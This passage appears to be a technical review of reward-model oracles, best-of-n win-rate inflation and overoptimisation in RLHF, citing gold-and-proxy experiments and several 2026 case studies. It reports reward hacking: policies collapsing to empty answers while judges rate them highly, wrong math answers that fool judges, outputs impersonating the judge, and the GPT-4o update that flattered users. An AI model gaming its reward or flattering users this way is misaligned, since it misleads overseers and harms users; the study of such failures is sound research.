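Experiments differ in how much of the judge's score reaches the policy. These four arrangements run from the least direct to the most direct.

1. **The oracle only labels pairs.** In Liu and colleagues' and Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the policy learns which of two answers won. The reward heads also label some pairs but train only on the oracle's labels, because, as Singhal and colleagues explain, their errors would otherwise reinforce themselves.
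2. **The learner optimises its own reward model, and the oracle judges.** Asghari and colleagues' policy trains on the scores of a reward model that the learner has fitted to the oracle's labels. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* leaves the policy unchanged. Its system draws several answers from Gemini Nano, a small Google model, and keeps the one that the learned reward model scores highest. A separate simulator then compares that answer with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano.
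3. **The policy trains directly on the oracle's score.** A team does this when it uses a ready-made reward model as the reward in PPO and then reports a win rate from the same model. The policy gets a numerical score for every answer it tries, with no label budget to limit it.
4. **The judge reranks answers at test time.** The policy writes several answers, the judge keeps its favourite, and the same judge then compares that answer with the reference.

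If the oracle is used only to label pairs, its errors can reach the policy only through patterns in the winning answers. Training the policy directly on the oracle's scores lets it search for answers that the oracle overrates. Reranking is more circular, because the oracle chooses which answers it will grade.

### What selection alone does to a win rate

The win rate for reranking can be calculated exactly. Suppose a system uses best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose also that this answer is compared with one fresh answer from the same policy, and that no two answers have the same score.

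Consider all n + 1 answers together. They come from the same policy, so each is equally likely to have the highest score. The system loses only if the highest score belongs to the reference, which has a probability of 1/(n + 1). The system's hard win rate is therefore

n / (n + 1).

For n = 20, this is 20/21, or 95.2%. The derivation assumes nothing about what the score measures. If a judge gave each answer a random number, and the same number whenever it scored that answer again, the win rate would also be 95.2%. It would be 50% if the judge drew a new number for the final comparison. Selection can inflate the win rate because a fixed judge gives the same answer the same score each time, which is also what makes it useful for comparing checkpoints.

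*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit on the best-of-n win rate when ties count as half a win. In the paper's simplest example, a policy has two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. The win rate stays below 75% however large n is, because half the time the reference answer is the good one and best-of-n can at most tie. Long answers rarely repeat exactly, so the formula is usually close for language models. By the paper's bound, if no answer has a probability above 0.1%, the win rate for n = 20 is within one percentage point of the limit.

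The averaged win rate is lower because it accounts for margins. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, the averaged win rate for n = 20 is about 82%, even when the scores are random noise.

A second judge gives a different result. Suppose both judges' scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. After standardising the scores, let M be the training judge's score for the answer it kept. The probability that the second judge scores this answer above a fresh one is

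Φ( ρM / √(2 − ρ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the possible values of M gives these hard win rates.

| Answers drawn | Training judge | Second judge, correlation 0.5 | Second judge, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 76% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 83% | 50% |

The training judge's column is the same whether the second judge agrees with it moderately or not at all, so it provides no evidence about how much anyone else would like the selected answers.

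Ordinary training is less extreme, because the policy has to generalise from past judgements to new prompts. A policy that learned from purely random scores would have nothing to generalise, so its holdout win rate would be about 50%. A high holdout win rate without reranking therefore shows that the policy has learned something systematic about what the judge rewards, which could be quality or an error in the judge.

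### Why holdout prompts do not remove a shared error

Write the oracle's score for an answer as

s = q + e,

where q is the quality that people want and e is the judge's error. The win rate depends on the difference in s between the policy's answer and the reference. If the oracle overrates both by the same amount, the error cancels. It inflates the win rate only if training gives the policy's answers more of the error than the reference answers have.

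Selecting for a high s tends to do this, because an answer can score well through high quality or through a favourable error. Gao and colleagues work out the division for independent, normally distributed q and e. The expected share of a lead in s that is a lead in q is

Var(q) / ( Var(q) + Var(e) ).

If the two variances are equal, half of every point gained is real. With best-of-20 sampling, the hard win rate under the oracle would be 95%, but the chosen answer would actually be better about 85% of the time. The policy still improves, though by less than its score indicates, which is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

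Holdout prompts reveal memorised answers but not an oracle's bias towards long answers, because that bias affects scores on every prompt. Suppose the oracle adds 0.4 points for each extra 100 words, and training makes the answers 200 words longer without making them any better. The policy gains 0.8 points and has an averaged win rate of 69% on both training and holdout prompts, although its win rate on quality alone is still 50%.

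### Gold and proxy reward models

To measure how far a policy's score departs from what it is meant to measure, an experimenter needs both a flawed judge and a correct one. In 2022, Gao and colleagues built such a pair from two reward models. A large "gold" model replaced human labellers, so its scores were correct by definition. They trained a smaller "proxy" model on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling, and scored the results with both models.

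The gold model is a reward oracle, and the proxy is the learner's own reward model. The proxy's score is what an experimenter would see if the same model supplied the reward and graded the outcome. That score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. This is overoptimisation, which Coste and colleagues describe as the usual result of optimising a fixed reward model for long enough.

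Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The team chose the formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d.

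Using a larger proxy or more labels raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. The policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent, normally distributed noise cannot explain the fall in quality. In the calculation with equal variances, half of each further gain in score is real, so quality keeps rising with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

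This can happen even with a judge that is almost always right. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers have a flaw that makes people rank them lowest, but the judge ranks them highest. If the judge ranks all other answers as people do, it agrees with people on about 98% of random pairs.

| Answers drawn | Win rate by the judge | Win rate by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% |
| 20 | 95% | 78% |
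| 100 | 99% | 37% |

A set of 20 answers contains at least one flawed answer 18% of the time, and a set of 100 does 63% of the time. The judge picks a flawed answer whenever the set contains one. Checking the judge on random pairs from the starting policy would reveal little of this problem, because the failure occurs mostly among the answers that optimisation selects.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) defines a reward model's error as how often it disagrees with the true reward on pairs of answers from the starting policy. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n sampling achieves the best possible win rate under the true reward if n is well chosen, but can fail if n is too large. The win rate under the reward model can't be used to choose n, because it rises with every additional answer.

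Methods that train only on pair labels, without a separate reward model, can also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

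### How much optimisation the labels can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, 2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy design with larger models and more data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. For every proxy, they found the n that gave the highest gold score.

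This peak rose roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The pattern also held with labels drawn at random by the Bradley-Terry formula, although a third of those labels contradicted the gold model's ranking.

Their theory offers a reason for the slow growth. It treats an answer's gold reward as a draw from a normal distribution, so choosing the best of more draws brings smaller and smaller gains. In this model, the KL divergence that a policy can usefully reach grows with log M. A policy that stops short of that level leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and training past it risks overoptimisation.

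Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to locate each peak. A team that trains on human labels would need further human judgements to find the peak. The study also trained no policies. It only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and it left tests with human preferences to future work.

### Four rounds of new labels

A common response to overoptimisation is to collect labels on the policy's latest answers, retrain the reward model and optimise again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether this solves the problem. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 410 million, and most of the proxies 70 million.

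In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model labelled them. The team retrained the proxy and then optimised the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Every 300 steps, both reward models scored the policy's answers to 2,000 unseen instructions. Nearly all the results come from eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. Training each new proxy on the labels from all rounds so far worked better than using only the latest labels or a constant-size sample from all rounds.

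Continuing from the previous round's policy was much riskier. In the third and fourth rounds, the average gold score of these policies never rose above zero. The new proxy had fresh labels, but the policy had already lost much of its randomness, so it was less able to find better answers.

Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted such diminishing gains. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculated that splitting the same total optimisation into k rounds adds an amount proportional to log k, so the second round adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The comparison is rough because they assumed each round continues from the last, whereas Wolf and colleagues' best method restarts.

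Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of gold and proxy scores, after putting both on the same scale. The mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round, including later rounds where the two averages had moved close together. A plot of average scores can therefore make a proxy look more faithful than it is.

### When the gold model is wrong

The gold-and-proxy design detects errors that arise between the oracle's labels and the policy. If the proxy has too few labels, or the policy moves to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, the gold score falls behind the proxy's. Asghari and colleagues' evaluation can also detect these errors, because their oracle is separate from the reward model that the policy optimises. The collapse they found in earlier online methods showed up in the oracle's win rate.

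The design cannot detect an error in the gold model itself. Write the two scores as

gold = q + e₁ and proxy = q + e₁ + e₂,

where e₁ is the gold model's error and e₂ is the additional error that the proxy makes in learning from it. Comparing the two scores reveals e₂, while e₁ cancels. If the gold model rewards confident claims without support, a good proxy will learn to reward them too. Both curves will then rise together as the policy becomes more confident, and the plot will look like a success. Repeated rounds of labels make this more likely, because they bring the proxy closer to the gold model, errors included.

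Combining several proxies doesn't help with e₁ either. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies that differed only in random seed and optimised for the lowest of the five scores. This eliminated overoptimisation with best-of-n sampling, as measured by the gold model. But all five had learned from the same gold labels, so an error in those labels would tend to affect all five scores.

Gao and colleagues call this their study's main limitation. Their example comes from earlier work with human raters, in which a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. People can reward appearances too, so replacing the oracle with people would not entirely remove the problem. The team also did not expect to see policies deliberately manipulate the reward model, because the models of 2022 were too weak. Models are now much stronger, so the study's smooth curves may be a poor guide to how they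 would fail.

Finding e₁ requires evidence from outside the training signal. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), a study of image generators, built its training preferences with a metric that reads text in images and tested with three other automatic evaluators. One author also compared images for 30 prompts, a very small human check. Separate evaluators help only where their errors differ from the training judge's. Two judges' scores could correlate at 0.5 because both track quality or because both rate long answers higher.

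## Cases where the training judge's win rate misled

Two experiments from 2026 compared the training judge's ratings with outside evidence, using standard benchmarks in one and an answer key in the other. In both, a judge gave good ratings to policies that had not improved or had got worse. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 after a related problem with user approval.

### Near-perfect win rates and empty answers

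*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choosing which pairs of answers to label works better than labelling random pairs. The researchers trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, on prompts for harmlessness, helpfulness or general instruction following. One version of the training labelled random pairs of the policy's answers. The other used a form of APL, one of the active methods that Liu and colleagues had compared with SEA. It keeps the prompts where the policy is least certain what to write, then picks the pairs whose answers differ most in DPO's implicit reward.

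The judges ranged from weak to strong. DeBERTa, a small reward model, picks the answer people preferred in 69% of Anthropic's validation comparisons, according to its model card, OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback*. Guessing would give 50%. The other judges were the 7-billion-parameter Beaver, a newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.

Win rates compare each policy with its own starting model. The outside measure is the average change in accuracy over seven standard benchmarks, on subjects such as school science and everyday physical reasoning. The table gives selected results as means and standard deviations over three seeds.

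| Judge, task and policy | Win rate, random pairs | Accuracy change (points) | Win rate, active pairs | Accuracy change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% ± 1.3 | −5.3 ± 1.5 | 96.7% ± 1.4 | −2.1 ± 0.9 |
| DeBERTa, harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% ± 38.7 | −11.5 ± 16.0 | 96.5% ± 0.3 | −0.9 ± 1.0 |
| DeBERTa, harmlessness, Gemma-2B | 78.9% ± 32.3 | −12.4 ± 14.1 | 97.4% ± 0.4 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
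| Beaver, harmlessness, Gemma-2B | 54.9% ± 19.9 | −9.6 ± 15.9 | 75.9% ± 20.2 | +0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Skywork, general instructions, Gemma-2B | 53.0% ± 3.1 | −9.6 ± 17.1 | 56.0% ± 10.5 | −9.4 ± 16.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, harmlessness, Gemma-2B | 68.5% ± 2.2 | +0.3 ± 0.1 | 65.1% ± 3.1 | +0.8 ± 0.1 |

The paper is inconsistent about whether the judge that labelled the training pairs also computed the win rate. Its method section mentions a separate judge for evaluation, but its algorithm has only one judge, and its description of the metrics assigns the win rate to "the specific proxy judge used in each experimental setting". For the GPT-5 runs on general instructions, the paper states that the same models labelled the pairs and computed the win rate. The other runs almost certainly worked the same way. If they used a separate judge, the results would be more worrying, because even a judge that supplied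 no labels would have missed the damage.

Oh and colleagues write that policies trained with DeBERTa often had win rates above 90% while losing more than 10 points of accuracy. The averages do not show this combination. Where mean accuracy fell by more than 10 points, the mean win rate was 74% or 79%, but individual runs varied widely. Three Llama runs had a mean win rate of 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7. Because no win rate can exceed 100%, one of them must have been at about 29% and the other two above 90%. By similar reasoning, one Llama run lost about 30 points of accuracy and the others much less. The published averages don't show whether this was also the run with the 29% win rate. If it was, DeBERTa's win rate clearly reflected the damage, but if not, a badly damaged policy had a win rate above 90%.

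Other rows are clearer. With Qwen3-1.7B and random pairs, the win rate under DeBERTa was about 98% in every run, but accuracy fell by around 5 points, with little variation between runs. With Gemma-2B and random pairs, the three win rates under Skywork must all lie between 49% and 57%, yet one of the three policies lost about 29 points of accuracy while Skywork rated it roughly equal to the model it started from.

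One run trained Gemma-2B with Beaver. At the start, the policy's answers to 16 sample prompts averaged 206 characters. By step 200 the average was 59, with 10 answers empty, and from step 500 all 16 were empty. Beaver's win rate for this policy still exceeded 70%. The policies trained on active pairs kept their accuracy, so this was probably one of the three random-pair runs. If so, the other two random-pair policies had an average win rate of at most 47%, and the policy with empty answers had the highest win rate of the three.

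A stronger judge did not reliably prevent collapse. The paper describes win rates with Skywork as around 50% to 60%, which fits Qwen3-1.7B, but Llama's win rate reached 93% on helpfulness prompts. On general instructions, accuracy fell by 9 to 10 points in five of the six averages with Skywork. With GPT-5-family judges, no average fell by even half a point, but those runs also used a fifth of the learning rate, so the judge may not be the reason.

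### Did active selection help?

Actively selecting pairs gave no consistent gain in win rate. In all six reported comparisons with a GPT-5-family judge, random pairs did better by 3 to 19 points. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it.

Active selection had its best results for Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where it avoided the collapses that occurred with random pairs. Training on random pairs with Beaver lost 9.6 points on average, but one run lost about 28 points and the other two lost little or nothing, so active selection may have avoided only one bad run in three. It did not prevent losses on general instructions, where Llama trained with DeBERTa lost 9.4 points on average with active pairs and gained 1.1 with random ones.

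These results are weak evidence against active learning as a whole. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. That method prioritises pairs for which the policy's implicit reward already strongly favours one answer, whereas SEA and information-directed exploration prioritise pairs whose outcome is uncertain.

### What the benchmarks can't show

The Qwen3-1.7B result may not show that the win rate misled, because school science questions do not measure harmlessness. A policy that has learned to refuse dangerous requests may score a little lower on them and still be safer than before. Without a separate test of harmlessness, we can't tell whether the 98% win rate DeBERTa gave those policies reflects a real improvement, only that their science scores fell.

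The reply works less well for the collapsed policies. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama policy trained with DeBERTa answered with a remark about a presidential election, and it gave an empty response to another harmless message. Readers don't need a benchmark to see that both responses are bad.

Oh and colleagues call Beaver a safety signal, but its model card, PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Reward Model*, presents it as a way to make a model more helpful. A judge of harmlessness could reasonably score an empty answer above one that helps with a crime, since the empty answer is at least harmless, but Beaver was not that kind of judge. The same developers offer a companion for making a model safe and harmless, described in PKU-Alignment's *Beaver's Cost Model*, which Oh and colleagues do not list among their judges.

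### Mathematics with a hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used self-play to train a model on GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school math problems. The model wrote four answers to each question, and the same model then judged which were correct without seeing the right answer. DPO then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou also measured exact match, which is whether each final answer matched the dataset's, but did not use it in training.

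Zhou ran the loop with Google's Gemma-3-12B using five seeds and tested each run on the same 256 held-out problems. A different model, Qwen3-4B, judged the answers again for three of the seeds.

| Run | Judge's pass rate | Exact match | Wrong answers that Qwen3-4B accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% → 81.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 61.7% |
| 2 | 65.6% → 86.3% | 24.2% → 23.4% | 34.5% → 63.8% |
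| 3 | 65.2% → 59.8% | 24.2% → 23.0% | 34.5% → 31.0% |
| 4 | 65.2% → 81.6% | 24.2% → 25.4% | not tested |
| 5 | 65.2% → 64.1% | 24.2% → 24.2% | not tested |

In runs 1, 2 and 4, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in exact match. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%. After training in run 2, only 60 of the 256 answers were right, but the judge approved 221, so at least 161 of its approvals were mistakes.

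We can convert a pass rate on single answers to a win rate if we assume that an accepted answer beats a rejected one and that every other pair is a tie worth half a win. The trained policy's win rate over the starting model is then 50% plus half the rise in the pass rate. For run 2, this is about 60% using the judge's grades and just under 50% using the answer key.

This is stronger evidence than a drop on unrelated benchmarks because the answer key measures what the judge was supposed to measure, on the same answers. A policy can lose accuracy in science while becoming safer, and someone then has to decide how much each matters. No such tradeoff arises when the judge accepts more wrong answers to arithmetic problems, because each one is an error.

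To find the cause of the rise, Zhou also ran a version with Qwen3 models that trained on exact match instead of the judge's verdicts. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed almost unchanged, so the inflation came from the judge's reward and not from DPO itself. Nor did the inflation depend on the judge becoming more lenient, since a frozen copy of the original Qwen3-4B judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers before training and 89% after it.

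The wrong answers shared no obvious surface trick. In the inflated Gemma runs, 40% to 44% of outputs reached the length limit, up from 14%. With Qwen3-4B as the policy, the wrong answers that passed became shorter on average, with a tidy layout and bad arithmetic.

Other judges often accepted the wrong answers too. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, Zhou required judges from three model families to approve an answer unanimously. Averaged over three seeds, this panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 65% after. The judges could do the arithmetic, though. When Qwen3-4B had to solve each problem before seeing Gemma's answer, it accepted at most 1% of the wrong answers from runs 1 and 2. Zhou concludes that seeing a proposed answer biases a judge that has not yet committed to its own.

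The size of the gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on an artificial restriction. Zhou made the models answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, which kept accuracy low. The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so at 24% accuracy it can reach 76 points. When Qwen3-4B could reason normally, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap after self-play was about 9 points in a single run. The experiment also had no fixed reward oracle separate from the learner, so it shows how a judge can fail under training but not how large the error would be in a typical oracle experiment.

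### User approval and the GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

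OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI compared the new model with the old one in an A/B test with a small number of users. These users seemed to like the new model, and most of the company's offline evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy either. The company launched the model because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers'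 impressions, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The same kind of approval therefore helped to train the model and then to justify its release. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This was a product release, not a reward-oracle experiment. OpenAI published no win rates and changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, so we can't tell from its account how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The approval also came from real people, so using human raters was not enough to prevent the sycophancy.

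### How far the cases generalise

In all three cases, approval from the training source looked like success but could rise without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. This overoptimisation, described in the previous section, requires an error that the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatic checkers and judges and concluded that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the judge errs. In one of the studies, flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's final accuracy in mathematics only from 76% to 72%. In another, accuracy was below 1% under a checker that wrongly rewarded answers with the trigger "python", compared with 86% under a correct checker.

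Whether a policy finds such an error is partly luck. Three of Zhou's five Gemma runs did, and many of the large average losses in Oh and colleagues' results are consistent with one of three runs collapsing. Gupta and Joshi describe another experiment where 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A single run can easily miss the problem, and averaging three runs can make one collapse look like a moderate loss in all three, so papers should report the result for each seed.

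The problem also occurs in larger models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the verdicts of a smaller, frozen judge as the reward. Accuracy on held-out mathematics problems rose to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. By 60% of the way through training, almost every answer contained commentary that impersonated the judge or another participant. So even if the reward agrees with an outside measure at one checkpoint, it may not at the next.

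A stronger training judge reduces some errors but not others. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter policies to satisfy checklists for medical and scientific answers. With a weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the score from a panel of three stronger models levelled off. With a strong judge, the two scores stayed close. But when strong judges compared whole answers without the checklist, they ranked the original model higher. The trained policy had become more complete but less accurate and less concise, and the checklist gave too little weight to accuracy and concision. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that some policies learned a style of answer that also earned undeserved high scores from judges not used in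 their training.

These cases don't show how often such failures occur. Researchers choose weak judges or difficult conditions partly to produce them, and in other experiments, such as Singhal and colleagues' *AERO*, different judges agreed. The cases are also more direct evidence about the quality of one policy than about the ranking of training methods, and most oracle experiments are meant to rank methods. Oh and colleagues' study has one suggestive comparison of methods. For Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, DeBERTa's win rates for random and active selection were within about a point of each other, but random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by 5.3 points and active selection by only 2.1.

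## Checking a result with other judges and reporting it

The AERO experiments illustrate what a second judge can add. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, supplied all the oracle's labels and computed the main win rate. Singhal and colleagues then tested the trained policies on two public benchmarks with other judges. The results largely agreed with the oracle's on one benchmark but not on the other.

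### How AERO chooses what to label

Like SEA, AERO has the policy write 20 candidate answers to each prompt and scores them with 20 reward heads. Each head votes for its highest-scoring candidate. AERO measures how divided the votes are by their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is a candidate's share of the votes. The entropy is 0 if all the heads pick the same answer and 0.69 if they split evenly between two. AERO then uses Otsu's method, a 1979 image-processing technique, to find the entropy threshold that best divides a batch of 128 prompts into low- and high-disagreement groups.

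The oracle labels a pair of answers for each high-disagreement prompt. For the other prompts, the heads label the pair they are most confident about, and these labels don't count toward the label budget. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, the oracle labelled about 43% of prompts. In a separate check, the heads' labels matched the oracle's on 76% of 6,381 pairs.

The team compared AERO with SEA, passive online DPO and COPO, which gives the policy a bonus for unfamiliar answers. They compared the methods at equal numbers of labels, up to about 27,000 for Llama-3.2-1B and 30,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. AERO had the highest oracle win rate for most of training, but its lead over SEA was small with the Llama model.

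Another version of AERO sent the same share of prompts to the oracle but picked them at random. Its average win rate was lower than AERO's at every label count the two had in common, and its area under the curve was lower in all three pairs of runs. If the choice of prompts made no difference, AERO would still have the larger area in all three pairs one time in eight.

### Nine positive correlations

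The first outside test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4-Turbo compares a policy's answers to 805 instructions with its own. At three points in training, Singhal and colleagues ranked the four methods by their gains under each judge and calculated the rank correlation. For four methods, this correlation is 1 − Σd²/10, where d is the difference between a method's two ranks.

| Point in training | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3-8B |
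|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Final | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

All nine correlations are positive, but four methods can be ranked in only 24 ways. Two unrelated judges would agree perfectly in 1 of 24 cases on average, have a correlation of at least 0.40 in 9, and have a positive correlation in 11.

The nine positive results are not independent, because the three checkpoints for each model come from the same training runs. If they were independent, all nine would be positive by chance less than once in 1,000 attempts. If each model counts as a single test, all three would be positive by chance about 10% of the time, so the table is mild evidence that the judges rank these methods similarly.

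The correlations also compare methods after equal numbers of training steps, when AERO had used far fewer labels than the others. Testing whether AERO saves labels requires comparing methods at equal label counts, and the AlpacaEval results include two such comparisons with SEA. With 18,300 labels, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 44.4% with AERO and 42.1% with SEA. With 27,300 labels, the 1-billion-parameter policy scored 11.7% with AERO and 10.8% with SEA. AERO scored higher in both comparisons, but three of the four scores come from single runs.

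### The same policies on Arena-Hard

Singhal and colleagues also evaluated the final 8-billion-parameter policies on the original 500-prompt edition of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as judge. The table gives win rates in per cent, with intervals for the last column.

| Policy | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30.2 | 29.7 | 18.0 | 17.0 (15.8–18.7) |
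| Online DPO | 34.6 | 40.5 | 18.2 | 17.7 (16.5–19.0) |
| COPO | 33.5 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 15.1 (13.6–16.3) |
| SEA | 37.8 | 44.4 | 16.6 | 15.8 (14.3–17.1) |
| AERO | 37.4 | 44.4 | 19.0 | 17.2 (15.8–19.0) |

On length-controlled AlpacaEval, every trained policy gained between 9 and 15 points. On style-controlled Arena-Hard, none gained more than 0.7 points, and the starting model ranked above SEA and COPO. The rank correlations cannot show this difference because they leave out the starting model.

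AERO's improvement on AlpacaEval did not carry over to Arena-Hard. Singhal and colleagues note that the Arena-Hard intervals overlap and conclude that this test barely separates the policies, but the intervals are narrow enough to detect a gain that large. AERO's odds of winning rose by a factor of 1.9 on AlpacaEval. The same increase in odds would raise an Arena-Hard score from 17% to 28%, far outside every interval in the table.

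### What changes along with the judge

| | Oracle test | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | Skywork | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4.1 |
| Prompts | UltraFeedback prompts kept out of training | 805 general instructions | 500 prompts |
| Reference answers | Starting model | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4 |
| Correction | None | Length | Length and markdown formatting |

Decoding also differed, with greedy decoding in the oracle test and sampling in AlpacaEval. With so many differences, a disagreement between two tests could have several explanations. The policy may have learned behavior that Skywork scores highly but other judges don't, or it may have improved only on prompts like those in training. It may also beat its starting model more often while still losing to a much stronger reference.

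Length control is meant to remove the effect of a judge's preference for long answers. AlpacaEval fits a statistical model to the judge's choices, with the difference in length as an input, and then predicts the win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose a policy wins 60% of comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1, and the extra length of its answers accounts for a factor of 1.35 in the fitted model. Dividing 1.5 by 1.35 gives corrected odds of 1.11 to 1, or a win rate of 53%.

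The length correction can also raise a score. AERO's 8-billion-parameter policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model, averaging 1,671 against 1,994. Its gain on AlpacaEval was 7.2 points before the correction and 14.7 after it, so about half of the reported improvement depends on the length model. With the 1-billion-parameter policy, COPO led AERO by 0.9 points on raw win rate but trailed it by 0.6 after the correction, though both differences are close to the noise. A paper should report both figures, because if a shorter answer leaves out something useful, the correction may raise the policy's score despite the omission.

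An experimenter who has saved the policy's greedy answers and the reference answers can easily have a second judge compare the same pairs, so any difference in the win rate comes from the judge. New prompts and stronger references are also worth testing, but separately.

### Degrees of separation

A second judge's agreement is stronger evidence when that judge has less in common with the training judge. Experiments from 2026 used second judges that differed from the training judge to varying degrees.

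**The same judge on new prompts.** In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer technical questions. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, scored the answers against checklists. On new questions, the trained model's average score from the same judge was 71.7%, up from 26.1% before training. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out from this score that the model exploited the judge. Accuracy on four benchmarks with checkable answers also rose, by 5.1 points on average, so at least some of the improvement was probably real. But the evidence comes from one training run, and most of the benchmark gain came from two versions of GPQA, a four-option science test on which the starting model did no better than guessing.

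**A larger judge from the same family** may avoid mistakes that come from the training judge's limited ability, but it could have similar preferences. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B to score training answers and Qwen3-32B for the final evaluation. It tested GEAR, a way of combining checklist scores that reduces the credit for one item when another item it depends on fails. For example, an answer gets less credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. GEAR beat an ordinary weighted sum by 6.8 points on average with Qwen3-32B as the judge, and by 6.0 with each benchmark's own evaluators, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini. Preferences shared by the Qwen models therefore probably explain little of the result.

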